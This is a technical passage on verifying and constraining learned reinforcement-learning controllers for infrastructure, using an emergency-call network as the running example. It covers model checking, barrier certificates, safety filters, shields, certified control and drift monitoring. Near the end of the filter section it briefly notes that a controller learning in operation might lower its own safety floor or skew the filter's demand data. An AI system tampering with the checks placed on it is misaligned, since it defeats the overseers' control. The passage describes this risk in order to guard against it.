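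Bounded model checking examines several steps together. The engineer makes k copies of the neural network, connects them with rules for how the surroundings respond to each action, and searches for a sequence of k steps that ends in a violation. If the rules are exact, any violation found is real. If the rules also allow responses that cannot happen in practice, a violation may be impossible, but a proof that no violation exists within k steps is still valid. The computation needed rises steeply with k, because k copies of a network with n neurons have up to 2ᵏⁿ combinations of neuron states. Eight steps of the example network also cover only 80 seconds of a day's operation.

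An invariant avoids the limit on time. This is a condition that is true at the start and that no step can make false. Let q be the backlog of emergency traffic, measured in the units needed to clear it in one interval. Suppose that at most 30 units of new emergency traffic arrive per interval, and that an engineer has proved two facts about the controller:

- It always gives emergency calls at least 20 units.
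- It gives them at least 30 units whenever q is above 10.

If the backlog is at most 10, it can grow by at most 10 in the next interval, so it won't exceed 20. If it is between 10 and 20, it can't grow, because the controller serves at least as much as arrives. A backlog that starts at zero therefore never exceeds 20.

A barrier certificate expresses the same idea as a function B of the system's state. Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced the method in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). In a form suited to a controller that acts in steps, B has to satisfy three conditions:

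1. B is zero or less in every starting state.
2. B is above zero in every unsafe state.
3. If B is zero or less now, it is zero or less after the next step, whatever the surroundings do within the assumed limits.

If a backlog above 25 causes unacceptable delay, B = q − 20 is a barrier certificate for the example. The system starts at B = −20, every unsafe state has B above 5, and no step can take B from zero or less to above zero. Finding a suitable function is the hard part. B can be a trained neural network if a verifier confirms that it meets all three conditions.

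The certificate fails if the assumption about arrivals is wrong. If 35 units of traffic arrive per interval instead of 30, a backlog of 20 can grow to 25 after one interval and 30 after the next. Whoever approves the proof has to judge whether an accident could bring that much traffic.

### What verification found in learned network controllers

Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, presented what they believed was the first framework for formally verifying controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning. They applied it to DeepRM, which schedules jobs on shared computers; Pensieve, which chooses the picture quality of streamed video; and Custard, which sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues extended the method to longer sequences and to Aurora, which also sets sending rates. The table gives some of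 their results.

| Controller | Requirement | Result | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | Start the only waiting job, a large one, when the machines are idle | Proved | 2019 |
| DeepRM | Start one of five small jobs when half the capacity is free | Counterexample | 2019 |
| DeepRM | Start nothing when the machines are full | Counterexample | 2019 |
| Custard | Don't stay for ever at a low rate on an otherwise empty link | No counterexample for a state that repeats unchanged | 2019 |
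| Pensieve | Don't stream a whole short video at the lowest quality on a fast connection | Counterexamples for every length from 2 to 8 steps | 2021 |
| Pensieve | Don't keep choosing higher quality on a very slow connection | No counterexample up to 8 steps | 2021 |
| Aurora | Eventually send faster when conditions are excellent | Counterexample at 2 steps | 2021 |
| Aurora | Send more slowly when many packets are lost | Counterexample at 1 step | 2021 |
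| Aurora | Don't hold or raise the rate for ever while many packets are lost | No counterexample up to 8 steps; out of time at 9 | 2021 |

Any engineer would expect a working controller to meet these requirements. In the Aurora counterexample for excellent conditions, the controller kept lowering its sending rate until it reached the minimum, then stayed there. DeepRM's failures came from the way its inputs describe the use of each resource as a picture. Many different pictures represent the same level of use, and Kazak and colleagues found that replacing one picture with an equivalent one could trigger a bad decision.

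The counterexamples don't prove that the complete systems were unsafe, because some include hand-written checks that override the network. For Aurora and Custard, the researchers also had to replace a mathematical function that their tool couldn't handle and retrain the networks, so the results apply to close substitutes for the original networks. A network from a different training run might pass verification.

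More training of the same kind didn't help, however. Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora after each of seven rounds of training. It met two of the four requirements after the first round and never met the other two. They suspect the rewards caused these failures, since a controller quickly learns to avoid whatever is heavily penalised. Pensieve's reward penalised interruptions severely, which may explain why it was cautious on slow connections and needlessly cautious on fast ones. An operator could use the same procedure as an acceptance test and treat a requirement that training never satisfies as a sign that the reward is wrong.

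The work also shows that checking time increases quickly with the number of steps. For the last Aurora requirement, checking up to three steps took seconds, four to six took minutes, and seven or eight took hours. Checking nine steps exceeded the 24-hour limit, although Aurora's network has only 48 neurons.

### Network sizes in 2026

The closest published case to the example network is CMARS, a learned controller that assigns radio capacity to groups of users. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues checked several versions of it in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026). Earlier studies of network controllers mostly fixed an input and a forbidden action and examined small changes to that input, which left most of the input range unexamined. The 2026 method compares two copies of the controller and searches the whole input range for a pair of slightly different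 inputs that lead to very different actions.

For a version of CMARS with 30 possible allocations, the researchers treated a jump of 16 units or more as a violation. This leaves 210 pairs of outputs to rule out, each requiring a separate search. In one extreme counterexample, a change of at most 0.001 in inputs scaled from 0 to 1 raised an allocation from 3 units to 29. Traffic was light, so the jump would probably have wasted capacity without cutting anyone off. But ordinary measurement noise could cause it, and random tests would be unlikely to find the narrow range of inputs where it occurs.

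The CMARS networks have two or three hidden layers of 32 neurons, or roughly 2,200 to 3,700 parameters. One tool settled every question about the two-layer networks within the ten-minute limit per search. It ran out of time on some questions about the three-layer networks, where different tools succeeded on different questions. With 15 possible allocations, the three-layer network also violated the requirements far more often than the two-layer one.

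The tools settled most questions about two versions of Pensieve, with about 27,000 and 103,000 parameters, when the researchers restricted each input to the middle 60% or 80% of its range. On the full range, many questions remained open. If 19 of Pensieve's 25 inputs vary, restricting each to its middle 80% leaves only about 1.4% of the possible combinations, and it excludes the combinations of extreme values where unusual emergencies would lie.

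The smaller Pensieve earned almost the same reward as the larger one but had about 45% fewer unresolved verification queries. An operator can therefore make verification easier by asking for the smallest network that performs well enough. Removing inputs that carry no useful information also helps, as the DeepRM failures suggest, and so does using ReLU neurons, which most verification tools support.

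The size of network that tools can verify depends heavily on the question. Eliyahu and colleagues put the limit in 2021 at tens of thousands of neurons, but only for a single decision and a very small range of inputs. For wide ranges, the 2026 results suggest that tools can usually settle questions about networks with a few thousand parameters, and only some questions about networks with 100,000.

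### Statistical certificates

A controller may be too large to prove safe, and its failures may be too rare for a short test to reveal. Conformal calibration offers a weaker guarantee than a proof but does not require analyzing the controller's parameters. Suppose someone has a method for predicting which controllers are unsafe, has tried it on 500 controllers whose true quality is known, and has ranked the 500 prediction errors by size. If the next controller comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is larger than the 451st smallest of the original errors is therefore at most 50 in 501, or just under 10%.

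Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, use this idea to decide whether a trained controller may run an industrial process. The operator first writes a contract, which specifies the mix of ordinary and stressful conditions, the highest acceptable failure probability (5%), the tolerated risk of a wrong approval (10%) and a fallback controller. The software then proceeds in three stages:

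1. It simulates the controller under about 150 combinations of stresses such as sensor noise and delay, concentrating on those near the boundary between success and failure.
2. A neural network uses the results to compute a risk score p̂ between 0 and 1.
3. The software adds a safety margin m, taken from the ranking of past errors, and returns "deploy" if p̂ + m is at most 5%, "no-go" if p̂ alone is above 5%, and "abstain" otherwise.

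After an abstention, the fallback controller runs the process.

The error is zero for a safe controller and 1 − p̂ for an unsafe one, where p̂ is the network's score. Suppose 100 of the 500 calibration controllers are unsafe, and the network gives 60 of them a score of 0.97 and the other 40 a score of 0.50. The sorted errors are then 400 zeros, 60 values of 0.03 and 40 values of 0.50, so the 451st smallest is 0.03. A new controller with a score of 0.01 gets "deploy", one with 0.03 gets "abstain" and one with 0.20 gets "no-go".

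A controller can get "deploy" only if p̂ and the margin are both at most 0.05. If such a controller is unsafe, its error is at least 0.95, which is larger than the margin. The guarantee follows because the error exceeds the margin for at most 10% of new controllers.

Like the risk budget for translated goals, that 10% is a share of all candidates, so more than 10% of the approved controllers can be unsafe. If fewer than 50 of the 500 calibration controllers are unsafe, the margin is zero, and an operator could approve every candidate and still stay within roughly the same 10%. If 50 or more unsafe controllers have scores below 0.95, the margin exceeds 0.05 and the software can't approve anything. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the network identifies most unsafe controllers with near certainty.

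Jang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated plants. One is a digital twin of a paper mill with 18 sensors, in which the paper's weight must stay within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%. The other is Tennessee Eastman, a public model of a chemical plant with 52 measurements and 21 kinds of disturbance. On average, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe (3.7% for the paper mill and 5.1% for the chemical plant), compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The software reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases. These experimental results are better than the guarantee requires.

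They depend on conditions staying close to the contract. When the simulated conditions shifted by 10%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it rose to 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the share at the 30% shift to 9.2%.

The guarantee itself needs several assumptions:

- The new controller comes from the same source as the calibration controllers.
- The data for calibration are separate from the data used to search for failures and to train the risk network.
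- The risk network stays fixed.
- The simulator represents the plant.

Operators will find it hard to meet the common-source requirement. The 500 calibration controllers came from 18 training set-ups, each repeated with about 28 random starts. An operator would normally train many controllers and submit the best one, which makes the candidate different from the rest. Choosing a candidate by its test results causes the same problem here as in ordinary testing. The separate-data requirement is easier to meet but just as important, because simulations chosen for being close to failure are a poor guide to how often failure occurs in normal use.

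A 5% chance of failure in a simulated run may be tolerable for the paper mill, because the fallback is available and bad paper can go back into the process, but it would be far too high for emergency calls. Tightening the tolerated risk of a wrong approval from 10% to 0.1% would require at least 999 calibration controllers, each of which needs hundreds of simulated runs to establish its true quality.

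### Repair after a failed proof

A controller that fails verification may still work well almost everywhere. Engineers can retrain it on the counterexample, but this changes the parameters that also determine its behaviour everywhere else. Zangooei and colleagues followed Pensieve through its training and saw requirements that held at one stage fail at a later one.

A local patch is enough for a single decision. In the one-neuron example, the allocation falls below 35 units only when emergency demand is between 40 and 45 and telemetry demand is above 45. An engineer can raise the allocation to 35 in that small region and leave the rest of the rule unchanged.

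When harm builds up over several steps, the controller's mistake may come long before the failure. For example, a car that is already too close to an obstacle will hit it whatever the controller does next. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation called ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide all possible states into cells and take the same action throughout each cell.

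ReachECO calculates which states the system could reach after each step until it finds a group of states from which the controller's action could lead to an unsafe one. It then searches for another action that stays safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a safe path from there. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver chooses one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. The software then repeats the proof. It stops when another step adds no new reachable states, which proves the system stays safe indefinitely, or when it reaches a preset number of steps.

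In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved that, from about 96% of the safe starting positions in the chosen range, they would never hit the car in front. This took 19 seconds on average and changed the action in about 13% of the cells. When ReachECO was also given the states from which a crash was unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8%. Retraining the same controllers on their failures, with the same information, also led to a proof but changed the action in 97% of the cells. The repaired controllers earned a higher average reward than the originals.

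In a second task, steering a simulated car, the original controller completed 1,000 random runs without an unsafe event, but the proof failed because of a possible violation after three steps. By the formula for failure-free tests, 1,000 good runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, so the violation may be real and rare. It may also be an artefact, because the software overestimates the set of reachable states to avoid missing any. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and completed the proof, so there was no need to determine whether the original violation was real.

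Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few variables and call larger ones the main challenge. The number of cells may not be the biggest obstacle for infrastructure, since their spacecraft-docking task had more than 300 million. ReachECO also needs reliable limits on what each action can lead to. The laws of motion provide these limits for a car, but no such law determines how many people will call for help after an accident. The operator of the example network would therefore have to assume a maximum, as in the backlog calculation, and the repaired controller would be safe only up to that number of calls.

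## Limits enforced while the controller runs

Engineers can leave a learned controller unverified and instead verify a smaller component that can overrule it. This component, called a safety filter, sits between the controller and the equipment, checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break a hard limit. The controller can therefore be too large for any verification tool to handle.

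Proving a component correct takes much less work when the component is small. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) mentions an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines whose proof took 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. A filter for Goal 2 of the example network only has to compare one number with 20. The paper uses "trusted base" for the components on which safety depends, and a filter is a way to keep that base small.

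A filter has to account for more than the next moment, because a system can reach a state from which no later action can prevent a failure, as when a car is too close to an obstacle to stop in time. A state therefore counts as safe only if later actions can keep the system within its limits from then on, and the filter permits an action only if it leads to such states. Filters differ in how they identify permitted actions and in what they do when the controller proposes any other action.

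### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture runs a learned controller and a simpler, carefully verified fallback controller in parallel. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the designer defines a safe region, the states within the system's limits, and a smaller recovery region inside it, from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. The learned controller acts while the system is in the recovery region, and the fallback takes over when the system reaches that region's boundary. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, in which a secondary controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler design covers.

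In the example network, suppose again that a backlog of emergency traffic above 25 units causes unacceptable delay and that at most 30 units arrive per interval. The fallback gives emergency calls 40 units, so it reduces any backlog by at least 10 per interval. The learned controller may give them only 20, so the backlog can grow by up to 10 before the next reading. The fallback must therefore take over as soon as a reading exceeds 15. If switching takes one interval longer, the threshold falls to 5.

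*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) describes such a switch for simulated machines that have to keep their balance, including an upright pendulum and small drones. Before each action, the filter predicts the machine's next angle and hands over to the fallback if the angle would pass a threshold. For the pendulum, this threshold is 1.9° below the angle at which the fallback would need more force than the motor can supply. The paper proves, under simplified equations of motion, that the fallback never moves the three smaller machines further from balance. The largest machine, a drone with 12 state variables, doesn't meet the condition for this proof. The learned controller never triggered the filter in that drone's main test, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the fallback would have worked.

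*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (2020) adapts the idea to mobile networks. Several learned controllers and rule-based fallbacks each propose an antenna angle, and the filter chooses among the proposals using safety rules from experts. The design relies on the fallbacks being safe in at least some situations, and an operator would have to find out which ones.

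### Computing a shield in advance

A shield is a filter that software computes before deployment from a temporal-logic rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats the computation as a game. In each round the surroundings make a move and the controller responds, and the controller loses if the system enters a forbidden state. The software starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and deletes those from which the surroundings can force the system out of the set. It repeats this until no such states are left. The shield then permits only actions that keep the system in the remaining states.

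Suppose a new rule requires at least 40 units for emergency calls in the interval after the network detects a surge, but the equipment can raise an allocation by only 10 units per interval. In the model, a surge can begin at any time. If emergency calls have 25 units when one begins, they can get only 35 in the next interval, so the software deletes every state in which they have fewer than 30. The controller can always stay at 30 or more from the remaining states, so no more states need deleting and the computation ends. The shield will now block a division that gives emergency calls 25 units, even when there is no surge and the division breaks no rule at the time.

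A shield can act before or after the controller chooses an action. It can give the controller a list of permitted actions beforehand, much as the engineer earlier deleted every division with fewer than 20 emergency units. It can also let the controller choose first and replace the choice only if it is forbidden, which suits a controller whose supplier doesn't let customers change its list of actions.

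The model can be much simpler than the real network, but it must include everything the network might do that affects the rule. The shield is unsafe if the model omits any of these possibilities, and more cautious if it includes extra ones. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (2021) builds its model of a radio network from recorded data, which may not include the worst surges. If the model contains no safe sequence of actions, the paper's procedure modifies or relaxes the rule. An operator who uses this procedure should approve each relaxed rule, because it differs from the limit that was originally approved.

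### Correcting to the nearest permitted action

When an action consists of quantities, a filter can replace a forbidden proposal with the nearest permitted one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, express this as an optimisation problem that the filter solves at every step. For the example network, it is

minimise (a₁′ − a₁)² + (a₂′ − a₂)² + (a₃′ − a₃)²

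where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the proposed units for emergency calls, telemetry and public data, and the filter searches over all permitted divisions a′.

Suppose the controller proposes 12, 35 and 53 units, which breaks the 20-unit floor for emergency calls. Emergency calls need 8 more units, which must come from the other two services. If telemetry loses x units and public data loses 8 − x, the squared distance from the proposal is 64 + x² + (8 − x)², which is lowest when x is 4. The nearest permitted division is therefore 20, 31 and 49.

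The nearest division may not be the least harmful. If the operator considers losing a telemetry unit more serious, it can multiply the telemetry term by three, and the result becomes 20, 33 and 47.

Markgraf and colleagues assume that the permitted set is convex, so any mixture of two permitted actions is also permitted. Without this assumption, more than one permitted action may be nearest to the proposed one. For example, if a rule allowed emergency calls either exactly 20 units or at least 40, a proposal of 30 would be equally far from 20 and 40.

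### Why the floor does not secure the delay goal

Suppose a disaster raises emergency demand to 35 units per interval and the controller still proposes 12, 35 and 53. The filter again returns 20, 31 and 49, so Goal 2 holds, but 15 units of emergency traffic go unserved in every ten-second interval. After twenty seconds the backlog is 30, above the limit of 25. If nothing changes, the ninth missed interval comes 100 seconds into the disaster. Goal 1 allows only eight in a day, yet the filter's log would show no breach after correction.

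To protect Goal 1, the filter needs a floor that rises with demand. With a floor of 35, the permitted division nearest to the same proposal is 35, 23.5 and 41.5. But the filter has to set the floor before the interval begins, so it needs a forecast of demand, and someone has to justify that forecast.

The upper limit on demand has to come from records of past disasters and a judgement about how much worse the next one could be. The operator could derive a safety margin by ranking past forecast errors, as in statistical certificates, but this assumes that new conditions resemble the recorded ones, and in a disaster they do not. The operator could also enforce a limit by refusing calls above it, but a refused emergency call should count as a miss.

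### Control barrier conditions

A control barrier condition restricts how quickly a system may approach a limit. The engineer chooses a function h that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter permits an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

Each step can therefore use at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin. If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative, because after k steps it is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value. Offline proofs with barrier certificates use the same reasoning to check a whole controller in advance, whereas the filter checks one action at a time.

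For a backlog q with a limit of 25, let h = 25 − q. If 30 units arrive and emergency calls get u units, the next backlog is q + 30 − u, or zero if that is negative. The condition holds if

u ≥ 30 − γ(25 − q)

| Backlog q | Minimum emergency units if γ = 1 | Minimum emergency units if γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, so the 20-unit floor applies | 25 |
| 15 | 20 | 28 |
| 20 | 25 | 29 |
| 25 | 30 | 30 |

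With γ = 1, the backlog may rise to just below its limit before the filter requires many more units. With γ = 0.2, the filter acts earlier and more gradually, but emergency calls get at least five units more than the floor even with no backlog. In both cases the guarantee depends on no more than 30 units arriving.

### Evidence supplied by the controller

Checking a proposed action can require complicated software. For example, a filter for a self-driving car has to determine whether the road is clear, and interpreting the sensor readings may take a neural network that nobody can verify. In certified control, the controller has to find evidence that its action is safe, and a simple monitor checks the evidence.

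The controller submits a certificate containing the proposed action, sensor readings that the sensors have digitally signed, and sometimes a claim about what the readings show. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car with a laser scanner, and dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The controller discarded the readings that it attributed to snow and submitted the rest. The monitor accepted the certificate only if it passed three checks:

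- Every remaining point was at least the stopping distance away.
- The points covered the full width and height of the lane.
- The gaps between neighbouring points were small enough.

Each laser reading shows that the line from the sensor to the measured point is clear, so a valid certificate rules out any obstacle that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps. Jackson and colleagues also altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded readings from thin cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The missing readings left large gaps, and the monitor rejected the certificate.

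The monitor has 32 lines of code, and Jackson and colleagues verified it by hand. The controller has 2,162 lines, but 2,064 of them belong to two general-purpose libraries that the monitor doesn't need. However, the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it stops the car on a clear road if a fault prevents the controller from assembling good evidence.

For the example network, a certificate could contain signed counts of call attempts from every antenna. The monitor would check the signatures, confirm that no antenna is missing, and compare the total demand with the proposed emergency units. These checks would show how much capacity callers needed a moment ago, but anticipating a surge in the next ten seconds would still require a forecast.

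### Learning the safe region

If engineers can't write down which settings are safe, software can try to learn them from the network. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, did this for a mobile network whose signal processing runs on shared servers. Their method works in three stages:

1. The software observes normal operation. It uses a diagram of 220 variables and 367 cause-and-effect links, drawn from knowledge of the network, to estimate how different settings affect performance.
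2. A statistical model, called a Gaussian process, estimates each setting's chance of meeting the requirements and how uncertain that estimate is. A setting enters the safe region only if its estimate stays high enough after the software subtracts a margin for uncertainty.
3. The software tries the setting in the region that offers the most information for its cost, then updates the model and repeats the process.

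The testbed ran four 5G base stations as software on two servers, with simulated radio links. Hammar and colleagues first collected 168 hours of monitoring data. One task was to find processor allocations that kept data rates above 5 megabits per second and power below 95 watts. The other was to decide how large a load difference between neighbouring cells should trigger a phone's transfer, while keeping variation in packet delay below 3.75 milliseconds.

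In the phone-transfer task, the method learned about ten times more efficiently with estimates from the monitoring data and the diagram than without them. The estimates made little difference in the processor task, because the monitoring data covered only 0.6 to 1.0 processor cores and the method had to consider 0.3 to 3.

Hammar and colleagues compared their method with two established reinforcement-learning algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but only in a simulation of servers handling requests. The table gives the average number of unsafe trials before each method converged.

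| Method | Fixed safe region | Changing safe region |
|---|---|---|
| Hammar and colleagues | 6.1 | 19.8 |
| CPO | 60,342 | 23,412 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63,272 | 64,293 |

At 15 seconds per trial, 60,000 trials would have taken 250 hours on the testbed. The difference is large, but the rival methods learn a complete control rule that earns a high reward, while the new method maps safe settings.

The learned region is also too uncertain to serve as a hard limit. On the testbed, a setting counted as safe if it had at least an 80% chance of meeting the requirements, and the target was 70% confidence that the whole region was safe. The mathematical guarantee assumes that trials are independent and the network's behaviour doesn't change. Such a region could help an operator save energy or processing power, but emergency calls would still need a separate limit. Learning the region can involve unsafe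 trials, so it should be done first in a testbed or digital twin.

### How filters affect training

A filter that stops the controller from trying some actions need not reduce performance in the long run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest possible set of safe states. If the controller trains and runs with the same perfect filter, an optimal learned rule performs as well as the best rule that never breaks the limits.

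One study tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car in two tasks. The first approved an action only if a simulation showed that the fallback could still stop the car afterward. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and the controllers performed as well as or better than those trained without a filter. The second used a neural network to judge whether a state was safe. It reduced violations but did not eliminate them, so a learned filter needs its own evidence that it is safe. Calculating the largest safe set exactly is rarely an alternative, because the standard method becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables.

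Haroon and colleagues also found that the filter had a benefit. Their controllers learned how long they could wait between control updates, and the average wait was 1.27 to 1.84 times as long with the filter as without it.

Correction to the nearest action can still slow training. In the example network, proposals of (12, 35, 53) and (4, 39, 57) both become (20, 31, 49) and earn the same reward, so training does not steer the controller toward the milder breach. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposal and the correction. That squared distance is 96 for the first proposal and 384 for the second. In Markgraf and colleagues' four simulated tasks, one of which balanced indoor temperature against electricity costs, penalties generally helped, but they slightly reduced the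 performance of one algorithm in a navigation task where the best route ran close to obstacles.

A controller trained without regard to its filter may also keep pushing against the limit, causing erratic, jittery corrections (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*). Frequent corrections during operation are therefore worth treating as a warning sign. Rao and colleagues instead train a single controller for both performance and safety. It came close to zero violations in simulation, but the operator would still need a filter to enforce a hard limit.

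### From a verified filter to a safe system

It is tempting to argue that the filter is verified, so the system is safe. But the proof shows only that the filter releases permitted actions, as judged by its own model and readings. The conclusion also requires that:

- the model of the network is correct;
- the sensor readings are accurate;
- a permitted action always exists;
- the fallback works from the state it inherits;
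- the controller can't alter the filter.

The argument almost succeeds for Goal 2, which is much easier to protect than Goal 1. The filter sets the number of emergency units itself, so it needs no traffic model or sensors, and a permitted division exists as long as the minimums total no more than 100.

The proof that the fallback reduces the backlog depends on a correct model of the network. It assumes that a unit of capacity always carries the same amount of traffic. If heavy rain reduces that amount by a quarter, the fallback's 40 units carry only as much as 30 normally would, and the backlog may no longer shrink even though the proof contains no mistake. Haroon and colleagues tested for this kind of weakness by changing the mass of their simulated machines by up to 30%, and found that performance declined gradually. An operator could vary the traffic each unit carries in the same way.

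A filter can enforce a limit on emergency capacity reliably only if its readings are accurate. If a faulty counter reports an emergency demand of 18 units when callers need 35, a filter that relies on it will permit an allocation of 20. A digital signature doesn't prevent this, because it proves which sensor sent a reading but not that the reading is right. Certified control therefore leaves the sensors in the trusted base. The operator could compare call attempts at the masts with calls that reach the emergency centre, and have the filter assume the highest plausible demand when the two disagree.

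A filter needs at least one permitted action to choose from, and Markgraf and colleagues define theirs only for states that have one. When a surge needs 60 emergency units, the minimums set earlier for telemetry and public data leave too few, so no division satisfies all three limits. Deployed software will still do something, such as repeat the last division or return an error, so the operator should decide beforehand which limit to relax. Two filters on the same network can create the same problem if each blocks the actions that the other requires.

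Engineers should test the fallback from states that the learned controller produces, as well as from a normal start. Suppose the learned controller has switched off radio equipment to save energy, and restarting the equipment takes three intervals. The fallback orders 40 units, but only 25 are available until the restart is complete. With 30 units arriving per interval, the backlog grows by 15 before it starts to fall, so the fallback can recover only from a backlog of 10 or less. The learned controller can add 10 in a single interval, so the fallback would have to take over as soon as any backlog appears.

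Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so a controller that learns in operation may learn to lower the 20-unit floor if it can change it. The filter that enforces the floor should run on separate hardware, or at least in a part of the system that the controller can't modify, and the equipment should accept commands only from the filter.

The controller may also influence the filter through data. Suppose the filter retrains its demand forecast every night on recorded traffic. If poor service makes callers give up, recorded demand falls, and the filter permits even fewer emergency units. Keeping the forecast fixed until someone has reviewed the new data would prevent this.

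## Monitoring in operation

A safety filter checks one action at a time, using assumptions that engineers fixed before deployment, such as a maximum of 30 arriving units per interval. These assumptions can become false over several weeks even if no single action breaks a limit. Monitoring compares the system's behavior over many intervals with the evidence used to approve the controller. It can therefore reveal drift, a gradual change that makes this evidence less valid.

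### Four things to monitor

The operator needs to know whether:

- conditions are still inside the operating envelope, the range for which there is evidence that the controller works;
- the network is meeting its goals;
- the controller behaves as it did in tests;
- the software, data and goals are the approved versions.

Each of these needs a measurable signal, a threshold and an action agreed in advance. For the example network, they could be as follows:

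| What to monitor | Signal | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Traffic, delay and radio readings, compared with the tested range | Outside the range, or missing, for two intervals in a row | The fallback controller takes over |
| Goals | Running score of missed intervals | 12.5 | The fallback takes over and an engineer investigates |
| Controller behaviour | Proposals that the filter corrects each day | 40, twice the average in shadow mode | An engineer reviews the proposals the same day |
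| Approved versions | Digital fingerprints of the parameters, filter, sensor settings and goals | Any mismatch | The fallback takes over and staff restore the approved copy |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file almost certainly changes the code. A controller that learns every night gets a new fingerprint every night, so a fingerprint check works only if someone approves each new version before it takes over.

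Separate signals also help engineers find the cause of a problem. If misses increase on the day a fingerprint changes, the new file is the likely cause. If the fingerprints match and the readings are in range, the cause may be something the sensors don't measure.

The filter's corrections need a separate signal because the record for Goal 2 stays perfect however bad the controller's proposals are. A day without corrections may also mean that the filter is disconnected. An engineer can test the filter by submitting a division with 19 emergency units, which would do little harm if the filter failed to correct it.

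The agreed action must suit the situation that triggers it. The fallback's 40 units are too few for a large surge, so the operator should approve in advance a separate division of resources for surges.

### A cumulative-sum test

The simplest alarm for Goal 1 would sound at the ninth miss of the day. But a controller that misses 0.1% of intervals, the highest rate the goal allows, would trigger it on about half of all days. A cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, instead detects a lasting rise in the miss rate.

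The engineer chooses a normal rate, here 0.1%, and a rate that should raise the alarm, here 1%. After each interval, the software adds a number w to a running score S. This number is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at the higher rate:

- For a miss, w = ln(0.01 / 0.001) = 2.303.
- For a success, w = ln(0.99 / 0.999) = −0.00905.

The new score is max(0, S + w), so a long run of successes can't push it below zero. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 12.5.

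It takes about 254 successes, or 42 minutes, to cancel one miss. At the normal rate, misses are on average 1,000 intervals apart, so the score usually returns to zero between them. At 1% they are 100 intervals apart, and the score climbs. Its average change per interval is then

0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.0141

so it reaches 12.5 after about 890 intervals, or 2.5 hours. The average time between false alarms at the normal rate is at least e^12.5 intervals, by a standard result for this test. That is about 268,000 intervals, or 31 days.

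Raising the threshold by 2.303 increases the minimum average gap between false alarms tenfold, to about 310 days, but delays detection by only 27 minutes.

A test designed for a large rise is slow to detect a small one. If the miss rate rises to 0.3%, the network misses 26 intervals a day, three times its allowance. But the test's score rises on average only when the miss rate is above about 0.39%, so at 0.3% it still tends to fall, and the alarm may take several days. A second test designed for a rise to 0.2%, with the same threshold, would detect the 0.3% rate in about 32 hours. However, each additional test adds its own false alarms.

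The 31-day figure also depends on misses being independent. In practice they cluster, and six in a row add 13.8 to the score, so one bad minute can trigger the alarm without any lasting change.

Starting from a score of zero, the alarm also needs at least six misses to trigger, so the test is too slow for a sudden failure. In the earlier disaster example, emergency calls need 35 units but get only 20, and the backlog passes its limit of 25 after 20 seconds. The alarm sounds after 70 seconds, when the backlog is 105. If the fallback takes over immediately with 40 units, it removes 5 units per interval and needs another 160 seconds to bring the backlog back to 25. By then the network has missed its limit in 21 intervals, against a daily allowance of eight. Only limits that act before each command can stop a fast failure, although a cumulative-sum monitor can catch drift.

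### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor of the operating envelope can raise an alarm before any goal fails. The simplest kind checks each reading against a fixed range, as the research factory does for its storage temperature. But this check can't detect an unusual combination of readings that are each within range.

Suppose that emergency and public-data traffic normally rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. Let z₁ and z₂ be their distances from their averages, in standard deviations. A common measure of how unusual the pair is, called the Mahalanobis distance, is

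D = √[(z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)]

If emergency traffic and public-data traffic are both two standard deviations above average, D is 2.1. If emergency traffic is two above and public-data traffic is two below, D is 8.9. A range check would treat the two cases alike, although the second is far more unusual and could mean that phones have lost their data connection during an emergency.

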